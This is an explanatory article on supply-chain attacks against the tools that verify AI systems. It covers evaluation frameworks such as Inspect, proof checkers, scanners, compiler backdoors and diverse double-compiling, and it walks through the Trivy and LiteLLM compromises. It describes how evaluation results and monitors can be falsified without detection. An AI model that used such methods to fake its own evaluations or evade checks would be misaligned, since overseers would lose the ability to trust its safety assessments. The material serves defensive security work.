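# Supply-chain attacks on the tools that verify AI systems, and cross-checking as a defence

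## What it means to replace a verification tool

A verification tool is software that people rely on to accept or reject a claim about an AI system or its work. Governments and AI companies use these tools to measure what a model can do, mathematicians to check proofs that a model wrote, and firms to look for malicious code in a model file before loading it. Hardly anyone who reads a tool's report repeats the computation. An attacker who wants a false verdict can therefore tamper with either the report or the software that produces it.

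A forged result is a single false report, made without changing the tool. A laboratory might edit a score in a log file, for example. The forgery covers only one claim, and anyone who runs the genuine tool on the same system can contradict it, though this isn't always easy. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) studied AI workflows whose output varies from run to run, where one party records a claim and a challenger re-runs the work to test it. An invented claim can match its own hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file), so only re-running could expose it. When attackers wrote their claims to slip past the acceptance threshold, the challenger rejected 3 of 15 with one re-run and 2 of 15 with more re-runs.

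Tool substitution means replacing a verification tool, or something it is built from, so that people can no longer trust its reports. Attackers have already done this to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. One substitution can falsify every later report, including reports on systems built after the attack. Re-running the verification doesn't help if the people re-running it also have the replaced tool.

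An attacker gains more from replacing a verification tool when more people share it. The best example in AI testing is *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for evaluating language models. According to the institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, gave up its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. An engineer at METR, another independent evaluator, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's work, and other government institutions have adopted it. An outsider would take agreement among these organisations as independent confirmation, even though they share a tool. Wider use also increases the attacker's risk of detection, because the altered file sits on many machines where somebody may examine it.

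### The tools in use

Six kinds of verification tool matter most for AI.

- Evaluation programs, such as Inspect, give a model tasks and score its answers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe how developers use them as release gates, so that benchmark scores help decide which version of a model goes into service.
- Proof checkers decide whether each step of a formal proof is valid. In Lean, a small part called the proof kernel makes that decision. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones.
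- Verifiers of neural networks try to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in some range, and not just for the inputs somebody happened to test. One of them, α-β-CROWN, returns "verified" or "falsified". In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) it returned 125 "verified" and no "falsified" on one image-recognition benchmark, and the reverse, 0 and 43, on a benchmark of traffic signs.
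- Scanners look for malicious code in models and packages. Hugging Face, the main public host of open models, runs every file through a malware scanner whenever someone commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.
- Some programs re-run inference, that is, the computation by which a trained model produces its output. The method in *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's output with that of a trusted reference implementation, the copy whose output the checker treats as correct.
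- Other services check attestations, which are signed statements from a chip saying which software it is running. In the scheme of *Attestable Audits* (2025), auditors run a safety benchmark inside protected hardware and publish the signed result in a public registry. Users can then verify that they are dealing with a model that passed.

### One tool along its supply chain

A supply chain is everything a program passes through before it runs: source code, build tools, dependencies, distribution and hardware. SLSA, an industry specification for supply-chain security, models it as a graph in which a program's chain includes those of all its dependencies. Inspect is a convenient program to follow because the institute documents it openly.

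The tool's source code sits in a public repository, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. An attacker who gets a change into the source has the widest reach, because every copy built afterwards contains the change. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone can read the change. SLSA's list of real attacks includes one on the PHP programming language, where an intruder took over the server that held the source and inserted two malicious changes.

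Dependencies are the packages of other people's code that a program needs. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 41 of them, and many of those need others in turn. Whoever controls one of these packages can run code inside the evaluation program without going through Inspect's own reviewers. Most of the 41 entries set only a minimum version, and ten, including the numerical library numpy, set none, so a plain installation picks up recent releases of most of them. Two institutes that install the same version of Inspect a month apart may well run different code. Inspect itself had about 90 releases between January and late September 2026. Other AI software has the same problem. Cesarano and Monperrus traced 48 open-source projects that people use to build AI systems and found 11,508 packages, with nearly four lines of inherited code for each line that somebody had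 chosen directly.

The next targets are the compiler and other build tools, which turn source code into the file that users download. Inspect's build includes a log viewer written in TypeScript, and Inspect runs on a Python interpreter and libraries that were built with a conventional compiler. A compromised build machine can add behaviour to the product without changing the source, so reading the source won't reveal it. Attackers did this at the software company SolarWinds, using an implant that added malicious code during each build. Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can even carry such a change into new copies of itself.

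Users then download the finished file, normally from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where the UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect. An attacker with stolen upload credentials or control of the server reaches everyone who installs the tool from then on, without needing access to the source or the build. The file often passes through other parties as well. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, count two parties when a developer gives software directly to a user, three when it goes through a central registry, and four when it also goes through a mirror, company proxy or cache. They consider a well-run registry fairly safe but note that intruders broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, in 2013.

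An attack at installation usually gains the attacker less because it affects only one machine or organisation. The exception is an attack that catches many people, such as a malicious package whose name resembles the real one. For some tools, building the software also runs its code. The Lean Language Reference warns that building a determined attacker's library without protection can compromise the user's system, after which no check run on that system is reliable.

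During a run, the evaluation program holds the access keys for the model it tests, and a replaced tool can steal them. A run also depends on things outside the tool's own files. Inspect can use a second model to grade the first one's answers, and whoever controls the grader controls the score without changing any of Inspect's files. The software under examination can also mislead the tool. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility that the code a party submits for re-execution merely loads pre-computed results.

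Finally, Inspect writes a log, which people usually read in its viewer. An attacker who edits one log has only forged a result, but one who alters the viewer has substituted a tool, because the viewer can then show false figures for every log opened in it.

Roughly, the later in the chain an attack occurs, the fewer people it affects, from everyone who will ever use the tool down to the readers of one report. The build and the download are arguably the most attractive targets, because an attack there affects nearly as many people as an attack on the source and leaves no trace in the code that reviewers read.

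### Hashes, signatures, rebuilds and what remains

PyPI shows hashes beside each file it offers. The SHA-256 hash of the installable file for Inspect 0.3.226 is a string of 64 characters beginning bd483ebf. Changing a single character of the file would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so in practice two files with the same hash are identical. But a hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who controls the download page can post the malicious file's hash next to it.

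A digital signature also shows where a package came from. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The developer computes the package's hash and signs it with the private key; the user recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. Kalu and Davis stress that this protection stays with the file through any number of mirrors. It doesn't help if the build machine is compromised, because the legitimate system signs whatever it has built. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, the malicious version then comes with a valid signature.

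Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. This takes some engineering, because build tools tend to record details such as the current time in their output. A rebuilder, meaning a party that builds a published program again from source, can then compare its own file with the published one. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes the aim as several parties agreeing on the correct result, with any deviation being grounds for suspicion. SLSA cautions that rebuilding does not protect against malicious source code or dependencies, and that the same attack may compromise all rebuilders that run the same pipeline software.

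People always have to take something on trust. A system's trusted computing base is the set of components, including hardware, whose failure could defeat the security of the whole system. Lean's documentation is unusually concrete about what its users must trust. The strictest procedure uses a program called Comparator, which builds a suspect proof in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and then replays it through the proof kernel outside the sandbox. The user still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel's code, Comparator, the sandbox, and a correct statement of the theorem. If the user switches on a second kernel, Nanoda, only one of the two kernels needs to be correct, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages.

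### Three comparisons

File comparison checks the tool's hash on one machine against its hash on other machines, or against the hash of a copy rebuilt from source. It is exact, takes little compute, and doesn't require running the tool. A match shows that the files are identical, but not that they are correct.

In an output comparison, people run the same tool on the same input on other machines. This covers influences that a hash of the tool's files misses, such as a tampered operating system or a faulty chip. With AI models, honest runs often differ because of harmless numerical noise. *DiFR* deals with this by fixing the random seed, which leaves a provider little room to deviate. Its check could then tell almost perfectly, within 300 output tokens, whether a provider had stored the model's numbers at much lower precision. Whoever compares outputs still has to decide how large a difference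 counts as suspicious.

Implementation comparison uses different code for the same job. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a similar approach, in which the company adds outside companies' scanners to its own picklescan. In the neural-network competition, α-β-CROWN and a separate verifier, PyRAT, both solved all 39 problems of one benchmark, and each returned 11 "verified" and 28 "falsified". Such agreement counts for less if both programs depend on a common source, such as the same library or download server. If the programs disagree, the cause may be an accidental bug rather than an attack.

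### An invented example

Suppose institutes in Oslo, Nairobi and Seoul all use an evaluation program called Gauge, which scores a model's saved answers to 100 hacking tasks. A regulator blocks any model that solves more than 20. A model called Heron solves 31. A separate team has written Plumb, which scores the same answers by the same rules. Neither program uses randomness, so genuine copies of the two always give the same answers the same score. An attacker has a version of Gauge that gives Heron a score of 12.

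| What the attacker replaces | Gauge's hash at the three institutes | Hash from a rebuilder | Gauge re-run at the other institutes | Plumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo's copy | Oslo's differs | Differs from Oslo's | 31 against Oslo's 12 | 31 against Oslo's 12 |
| The download that all three use | All match | Differs | 12 everywhere | 31 against 12 |
| The same download, with false scores for Heron only | All match | Differs | No difference for any model | Differs for Heron only |

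When the attacker replaces only Oslo's copy, every comparison detects the replacement, provided that the institutes share their results. But if the attacker controls the whole Oslo machine, its hashing program may also be compromised, so Oslo should copy the file to a different computer and compute the hash there.

The replaced download is much worse. Three institutes in three countries obtain the same hash and the same score, which looks like strong evidence, but all three ran the same file. The hash on the download page matches too if the attacker has changed the page. Someone who rebuilds the tool from the public source gets a different file, unless the attacker tampered with a compiler or dependency that the rebuild also uses. Plumb gives 31, which alone doesn't settle which program is wrong, but someone can now judge by hand the 19 or more answers on which the two disagree. If the institutes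 downloaded Plumb from the same server, the attacker could have altered it in the same way.

The version that falsifies only Heron's scores is designed to survive testing. Gauge scores every other model correctly, so a trial on familiar models finds nothing, and Plumb's scores may match Gauge's for a year before anyone tests Heron. If the attacker had put this version only on Oslo's machine, a re-run elsewhere would expose it only if Nairobi or Seoul also scored Heron. The rebuilder's comparison doesn't depend on anyone scoring Heron, because the extra instructions are in the file whether or not they ever take effect. Without a rebuilder, the institutes could score Heron's answers again under a different model name. If the altered program checks only the name, the score will rise from 12 to 31. A more careful attacker would tie the false score to something harder to disguise, such as a pattern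 in Heron's answers.

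## Theory: what comparing independent results can prove

A rebuilder can catch the replaced download of Gauge only by using a compiler that has not been tampered with. If the developer and the rebuilder both use a compiler that an attacker has altered, the compiler can add the false scoring to both builds, and the two files will match.

### A backdoor that is not in the source

Karger and Schell, US Air Force officers, described this attack in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974), a study of an early multi-user operating system. They noted that altering a compiled program leaves no trace in its source, but the alteration is lost as soon as somebody recompiles the program. An attacker can avoid this loss by altering the compiler instead. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in PL/1, so a modified PL/1 compiler could recognise the core's source and add a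 backdoor. The compiler was also written in PL/1, so it could pass the modification on to new versions of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler ones, and thought a foreign agent would regard even several hundred times their figures as trivial.

The idea took up only a few lines of their report, according to Multicians, a website on the history of Multics. It became famous through Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, who built such a compiler and made it the subject of his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with an old programmers' puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra material. Thompson then shows that a compiled compiler can contain information that is no longer in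 its source. His example is the vertical tab, a control character whose code is 11. The programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source once, compiles it and installs the result. After that, the source can define the vertical tab simply as the vertical tab, because the installed compiler supplies the number and passes it on to every later version.

Thompson's last step uses a backdoor in place of the number 11. One addition to the compiler recognises the source of the Unix login program and makes the compiled program accept an extra password for any account. Another recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the result. Thompson compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the additions from the source. Every later compiler built with it has the backdoor, although no source file contains it. He concluded that no amount of source review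 protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have chosen an assembler, a loader or processor microcode instead, where the change would be even harder to detect.

Accounts differ on whether anyone caught Thompson. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) reports that the compiler fooled another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. A set of personal notes called *Trusting Trust* relays a story that a colleague noticed the compiler's file growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, a bug in the attack gave it away. The attack does work. According to NYU course notes, the programmer Russ Cox, who published *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023), got the original code from Thompson and ran it on a simulated machine of the period.

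If developers rewrite the compiler's source enough, the added code no longer recognises it and stops passing the backdoor on to new versions. Wheeler considers this weak protection, because an attacker can include several triggers, so that one still fires when another fails, and programmers may mistake a malfunction for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

Several obvious remedies fail too. Users who compile everything themselves still need a compiler to start with. Many compiler projects run a self-test in which the compiler repeatedly rebuilds itself and the last two copies must be identical, but a corrupted compiler passes because each generation reproduces the corruption. Writing a tool in an interpreted language doesn't help, because somebody had to compile the interpreter. Compiling the same source with two different compilers and comparing the files doesn't work either, because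 different compilers produce different machine code, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave the same.

### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer posted a way round this last difficulty in 1998, in a few sentences. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions, proved that it works under them and tried it on real compilers. In the simplest case, somebody hands out a compiler A and says that A, compiling its own source s, produced the file. To check this:

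1. Find an unrelated compiler, T, that can compile s.
2. Compile s with T. The result, Stage 1, is a working compiler that does what s specifies, although its machine code looks nothing like A's.
3. Compile s again, this time with Stage 1. Call the result Stage 2.
4. Compare Stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

If C(s, X) stands for the file that compiler X produces from source s, the test is whether C(s, C(s, T)) = A.

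If A is honest, Stage 2 matches A even though T and A are different compilers. Wheeler explains why with a tiny program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two sound compilers will turn it into two different files, but both files print 4 when run. Stage 1 and an honest A are likewise different translations of one source. Their output is a compiled program, so they must both produce the same file when given s as input. An honest A produces A, and Stage 1 produces Stage 2.

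Suppose that A contains Thompson's backdoor. When A compiles s, it produces A again, so the self-test passes. But T has no code to recognise s and add the backdoor, so Stage 1 and Stage 2 are both clean, and Stage 2 differs from A. Developers often build a new version of a compiler with an older one. Step 2 then uses the older version's source, and anyone who wants assurance has to read both sources.

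A match is meaningful only if T translates s accurately. T can be slow, buggy or even malicious, provided that this does not affect how it translates s. The machines, the program that compares the files and the way the checker obtained the files can also be flawed, provided that the flaws do not affect this test. T must also support any non-standard language features that s uses. Two other conditions are needed for an honest compiler to pass. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and the checker must know how the developer built A, including the settings and libraries.

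Wheeler stated all this in formal logic, had a theorem-proving program find the proofs and had a separate program check them. The main proof has 19 numbered lines and works as follows. T translates s accurately, so Stage 1 is a faithful version of the compiler that s describes. Such a compiler translates s accurately, so Stage 2 corresponds to s, meaning it always behaves as s specifies. If A is identical to Stage 2, A also corresponds to s.

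Even if A is honest, it might differ from Stage 2, for example because it has some unused bytes at the end. Wheeler proved in a further theorem that honest compilers built in the ordinary way always match, but that theorem needs nine assumptions, while the main one needs five. A mismatch shows that at least one of the nine assumptions is false, but not which one.

### What a match leaves open

The test compares a program with its source, so it can't find a fault in the source. If someone has written a backdoor into s, then Stage 2 and A both contain it and still match. In 2003 somebody tried to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel's source, using two lines that looked legitimate but had one equals sign where a reader would expect two. The method does give people a reason to believe that reading the source is worth the trouble.

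A match for one release of a compiler does not show that later releases are clean. Wheeler describes an attacker who adds malicious code to version 2 of a compiler's source and removes it from version 3. If the developers build version 3 with version 2, version 3 may carry the backdoor although its own source is clean. Anyone who checked only version 1 would miss this, so it is safest to test every release before using it to compile anything. A match also applies only to the particular file tested, so others who want to rely on it need that file's hash to confirm they have the same one.

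The main dispute concerns T, the compiler used for the check. In *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, Silva and Pereira (2025) object that the method needs at least one trustworthy compiler, and that a backdoor may go undetected if both compilers are compromised. Wheeler accepts the point but thinks the attacker's task is close to hopeless. To escape detection, T must contain a backdoor with exactly the same effect on s, because any other corruption would show up as a difference. The attacker usually doesn't know which T the checker will choose, so would have to corrupt every plausible candidate, and the checker can repeat the test with several compilers or write a private one. Wheeler compares the resulting assurance to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. That seems fair where plenty of unrelated compilers exist, but the reply is weaker for a language with only one or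 two.

Silva and Pereira propose a check that needs no second compiler. It computes one whole number from the source and another from the compiled program, and the two must be equal. Each prime marks an element's position in the program, and its exponent marks the kind of element. One of the shortest valid C programs gets 2² × 3¹⁹ × 5¹¹³. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so an extra instruction changes the number. So far the method covers a subset of C that leaves out pointer arithmetic. It also requires the compiled program to keep the order of the source. Ordinary compilers rearrange code to make it faster, so their output would presumably fail the check.

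### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler. The files didn't match, and after much work he found two causes, neither malicious. The compiler mishandled a conversion between number formats, which made it generate slightly longer code than necessary when it compiled itself. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte slots without filling the two spare bytes, which then held whatever was already in memory. After he patched both faults, the files were identical.

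Another trial used two small Lisp compilers that Wolfgang Goerigk had written, one correct and one with a deliberate backdoor. Both passed the usual self-test. Diverse double-compiling gave a match for the correct compiler and a mismatch for the backdoored one. The part of the file that differed contained instructions to look for a login program, which a compiler has no reason to do. This was the only trial with a real backdoor to find, and it used a toy compiler.

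The largest trial was on GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux. Wheeler tested version 3.0.4, with Intel's icc 11.0 as T. Intel's compiler is a proprietary product from a different organisation, so the two were unlikely to share much code. He chose an old GCC partly because icc couldn't readily compile the newer versions he tried. The first comparison failed again. The build wrote the working directory's full name into the finished file, so both builds had to use the same directory name. GCC's build procedure also did not fully rebuild GCC, contrary to its documentation. It copied one library from an earlier stage, so the final file mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the procedure, the files matched bit for bit.

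The trial shows that the method works on a large industrial compiler. It doesn't show that the GCC that people were using was clean, because Wheeler built the copy under test himself. An earlier attempt to check the GCC in Fedora, a Linux distribution, failed because Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it built the compiler. The trial also covered only the C compiler proper, not the assembler or linker, and ran entirely on one Fedora machine, so a backdoor in the assembler could have affected both files equally. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, have since exploited this kind of gap with a tampered build tool used on both sides of the comparison.

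Wheeler thinks the method could extend to computer chips, but the final comparison would be much harder. Comparing two files is trivial, whereas deciding whether two chips are identical takes something like an electron microscope, and real chips have small defects. The result would also apply only to the chip examined.

### How much another copy is worth

Diverse double-compiling removes one common source, the compiler, from a comparison. A simple model shows why removing a common source usually helps more than adding another copy.

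Suppose that n institutes each have a copy of a verification tool. With probability c, their common source is bad, for example because an attacker controls the download server, and then every copy is bad. If the common source is good, each copy can still be bad for a local reason, such as a break-in at that institute, with probability p. Assume that these local failures are independent, so that a break-in in Oslo makes one in Seoul no more or less likely. All n local failures then happen together with probability pⁿ, and the total probability that all the copies are bad is

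c + (1 − c)pⁿ.

Take c = 0.01 and p = 0.05. These values are only illustrative.

| Copies | All bad, if there were no common source | All bad, with the common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

The second copy helps a great deal. The third makes a joint local failure twenty times less likely but lowers the total only from 1.25% to 1.01%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common source. However many copies there are, the total never falls below 1%. Halving c would lower the total for three copies to 0.51%. Two groups of three copies with entirely separate common sources would have a total of about 0.01%, though in practice both groups would probably share something, such as a chip maker.

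The independence assumption is optimistic, because one attacker may target all the institutes at once, or they may all run the same unpatched operating system. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly independent checks fail together for the same reason. If the chance of a local failure in the second copy is 50% rather than 5% when the first has one, the figure for two copies rises from 1.25% to about 3.5%. Writing separate programs for the same job removes much of the common source, but such programs also tend to fail on the same inputs.

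In this model, perfect agreement in a very large group can also be a warning sign. If bad copies all give the same false result, the chance that all the copies are bad is about 1.2% when three agree and about 63% when a hundred agree. With a 5% local failure rate, a hundred copies with a good common source would almost certainly include a few with different results, so perfect agreement suggests that something controls them all. This depends heavily on the failure rate. If local failures affected one copy in a thousand, agreement among a hundred copies would be unremarkable, and the chance that they are all bad would be about 1.1%.

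### Checking a sample

Re-running everything is often too expensive, so a checker may re-run a random sample. Suppose that a fraction f of the records is false and that a check always recognises a false record. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies this formula to an agreement between rivals over AI data centres, in which one party, the Verifier, examines the computing of the other, the Prover. A device at the edge of the Prover's data centre sends the Verifier hashes of all the traffic that passes through. The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover must produce the data behind them for checking at a separate facility. If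 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

When the same fraction of records is false, 3,200 checks work as well on a billion records as on a million, which makes sampling attractive for a large data centre. A 95% chance of detection takes about 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of records that are false, so if a cheat falsifies a tenth as many records, the Verifier needs ten times as many checks. Sampling is therefore good at catching habitual falsification but nearly useless against a single important false record. With one false record in a billion, 3,200 checks have about a 0.0003% chance of finding it. If an attacker alters only Heron's score, a checker would do better to pick out the important results and re-run all of them.

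The formula also assumes that the choice of records is unpredictable and that the Prover commits to the records, through the hashes, before learning which ones the Verifier will check. Real checks may also fail to recognise a false record when they examine it. In the study of AI workflows described earlier, a challenger with one re-run rejected only 3 of 15 claims that attackers had designed to escape detection. If each check had the same one-in-five chance of recognising a false record, and 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have only about a 47% chance of finding at least one.

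A common source sets a limit here too. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker has replaced the checking tool with one that approves everything, the 96% falls to 95%, and no number of further checks can raise it above 99%.

### When the copies disagree

When Gauge and Plumb disagree about Heron, the two scores alone don't show which program is wrong. If both programs are equally likely to fail, each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Similarly, in Wheeler's trials, the tcc mismatch came from ordinary bugs and the Lisp compiler mismatch from a planted backdoor, and only examining the files could tell them apart.

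A third copy makes majority voting possible, where users accept whatever result at least two of the three copies give. Under a unanimity rule, they accept a result only if all three copies give it, and investigate otherwise. The table below uses the same c and p as before and assumes, pessimistically, that bad copies all give the same false verdict.

| Rule | Users accept a false verdict | No verdict without investigation |
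|---|---|---|
| One copy | 6.0% | Never |
| Two copies, unanimity | 1.25% | 9.4% |
| Three copies, majority | 1.72% | Never |
| Three copies, unanimity | 1.01% | 14.1% |
| Five copies, majority | 1.11% | Never |
| Five copies, unanimity | 1.00% | 22.4% |

Two copies that must agree protect against a false verdict better than three copies that vote. A majority vote gives an answer every time, which matters for a system that has to keep running, but most users of verification tools can wait a day while somebody works out why two programs disagree. If all copies must agree, however, each extra copy makes investigations more frequent, and an institute that has to investigate a fifth of its results may start approving them without proper checks.

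Majority voting does particularly badly when the voters' programs have a common source. If Oslo, Nairobi and Seoul all have the altered Gauge and a fourth institute runs Plumb, the vote is three to one for the false score. A majority rule would accept that score and mark the one sound program as faulty, and somebody might then change it to agree with the others. If the institutes counted one vote for each separately written program, the vote would be tied, and somebody would have to look at Heron's answers.

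The number of programs an attacker must corrupt also depends on the rule. To get a dangerous model approved by three separate programs, an attacker must corrupt two of them under majority voting and all three under unanimity. To block a harmless model, an attacker must corrupt two under majority voting but only one under unanimity. A regulator who demands unanimous approval therefore makes it harder to get a dangerous model approved, but easier for a company to block a competitor's harmless model.

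## Incident reports: compromised scanners, build systems and AI packages

Nobody knows how often attackers corrupt a common source, and incident reports can't establish the rate because they cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. They do show how attackers have replaced real verification tools, in enough detail to work out which comparisons would have exposed the replacements. The best-documented case is Trivy, the security scanner that attackers compromised in March 2026.

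### What attackers replaced in Trivy

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. Many projects run it automatically whenever a developer changes their code, often through GitHub Actions, a service that runs a list of steps on a machine set up for the purpose. Aqua supplies one ready-made step, setup-trivy, that installs the scanner and another, trivy-action, that runs it.

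According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers stole a privileged access token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and changed its credentials but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, they redirected nearly all the version tags of trivy-action, and all seven of setup-trivy, to malicious code. They also published a malicious release of the scanner itself, version 0.69.4.

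A tag is a readable label, such as 0.24.0, that points to one saved state of the source code. Most projects refer to an action by its tag. Anyone with write access can point the tag at different code, and the release page keeps its old name, dates and description. A project that had used trivy-action 0.24.0 since 2024 therefore ran the attackers' code on its next scan, although nobody in the project had changed anything. The security company CrowdStrike downloaded all 77 tags of trivy-action and found malicious code behind 76 of them (*From Scanner to Stealer*).

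The attackers copied the author, date and message of each original version onto its replacement, but they made some mistakes. GitHub had signed the originals, but the replacements were unsigned. The replacements also had dates from as early as 2021, even though they were built on a commit from March 2026.

The replacement script has 204 lines. Roughly the first hundred collect passwords, access keys and other secrets from the machine, encrypt them and send them to a server whose name is Aqua's with two letters swapped. The rest is the genuine script, which runs the genuine scanner. Version 0.69.4 similarly ran the real Trivy while stealing secrets.

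Users therefore received a normal scan report. If one institute had scanned a program with the malicious Trivy and another had used a clean copy, both would have listed the same vulnerabilities. Repeating the scan in ten countries or running another company's scanner would not have exposed the substitution either, because comparing outputs can only reveal a substitution that changes them.

CrowdStrike noticed the attack on 19 March, when the script's behaviour triggered an unusual number of alerts from its software on customers' build machines. Its engineers traced the alerts to trivy-action. Aqua says the attack was contained at about 20:38 UTC that evening, but it also lists the malicious trivy-action as a risk until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers, who still had access, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software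 images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned everyone who had downloaded the affected images between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

### From the scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports roughly 3.4 million downloads a day. The project's build pipeline, which automatically tests and publishes each version, included a Trivy scan. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that the pipeline always installed the newest Trivy without checking the file against a known hash.

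In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe two further weaknesses. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there. They believe that the malicious Trivy read those credentials during a scan. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry from the Python advisory database, states the same cause as fact. LiteLLM's scanner had access to everything needed to publish a fake version of LiteLLM, which shows that a verification tool can be part of the supply chain of the software it checks.

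On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They bypassed the project's pipeline, so the source code on GitHub never changed. Both versions stole credentials. Organisations use LiteLLM's proxy module to run LiteLLM as a server between their own programs and the model providers. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded this module, and that the code in 1.82.8 also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

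LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the files were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while Snyk puts it at about three hours. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the malicious versions. At the usual rate, there would have been about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours, though many would have been of older versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

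The discovery was partly luck. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who investigated after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor and found that the new versions had no matching release on GitHub. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the crash to a bug that made the malware keep launching new processes until the machine failed. Trend Micro thinks better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. That may be too strong, since security firms also inspect new PyPI releases, but such malware could have kept stealing data for much longer.

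### Comparisons that would have helped

The simplest protection was to pin the tool to a hash, which means accepting only the version with that hash. On GitHub, each saved version of the source code has a hash computed from its contents, and projects that referred to trivy-action by hash kept the old code when the attackers moved the tags. Aqua and CrowdStrike both recommend pinning. Aqua adds that GitHub's "Immutable" badge did not protect users, because it also appeared next to the malicious tags. The attackers may have deliberately locked in their own versions.

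Pinning also protected some LiteLLM users. Organisations that ran the official Docker image were not affected in March because its dependency list gives exact version numbers. Those were enough because PyPI doesn't let anyone upload a different file under a name it has already used. A version number was not enough for trivy-action, where it was a tag that could be moved to different code.

Pinning keeps a dependency at whatever version the user chose, so someone who pinned trivy-action on the evening of 19 March would have pinned the malware. It also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pin. Because trivy-action downloads the scanner separately, pinning the action alone doesn't determine which scanner the user gets.

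Comparing the published package with the public source would have exposed the compromised March versions of LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites researchers at Endor Labs, who found code in the packages that was missing from the GitHub repository. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, recommends checking important dependencies this way, by downloading the package without running it, unpacking it and comparing it with the tagged source. After the attack, LiteLLM's staff made the same comparison for 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 Docker images, and all of them matched.

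The check is less decisive for trivy-action, because the tag itself pointed to the attackers' code, so the download and the tagged source would have contained the same malicious script. CrowdStrike instead compared the script behind tag 0.24.0 (17,592 bytes) with the one on the project's main branch (2,855 bytes), and the hashes differed. A legitimate old version can also differ from the current one, so somebody still had to read the script.

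LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but on 21 October 2026 attackers got past the new process too. LiteLLM (2026) says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. Help Net Security reports that the build records listed the source as a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, which differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The signatures were valid, and Ankura (2026), a consulting firm, notes that the signed files looked legitimate. But the official source tag for 1.107.0 does not contain the malware, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Users who checked only the signature would have accepted the release. Comparing it with the official source would have revealed the added files, and an automated check of the exact repository name in the build record would also have caught it.

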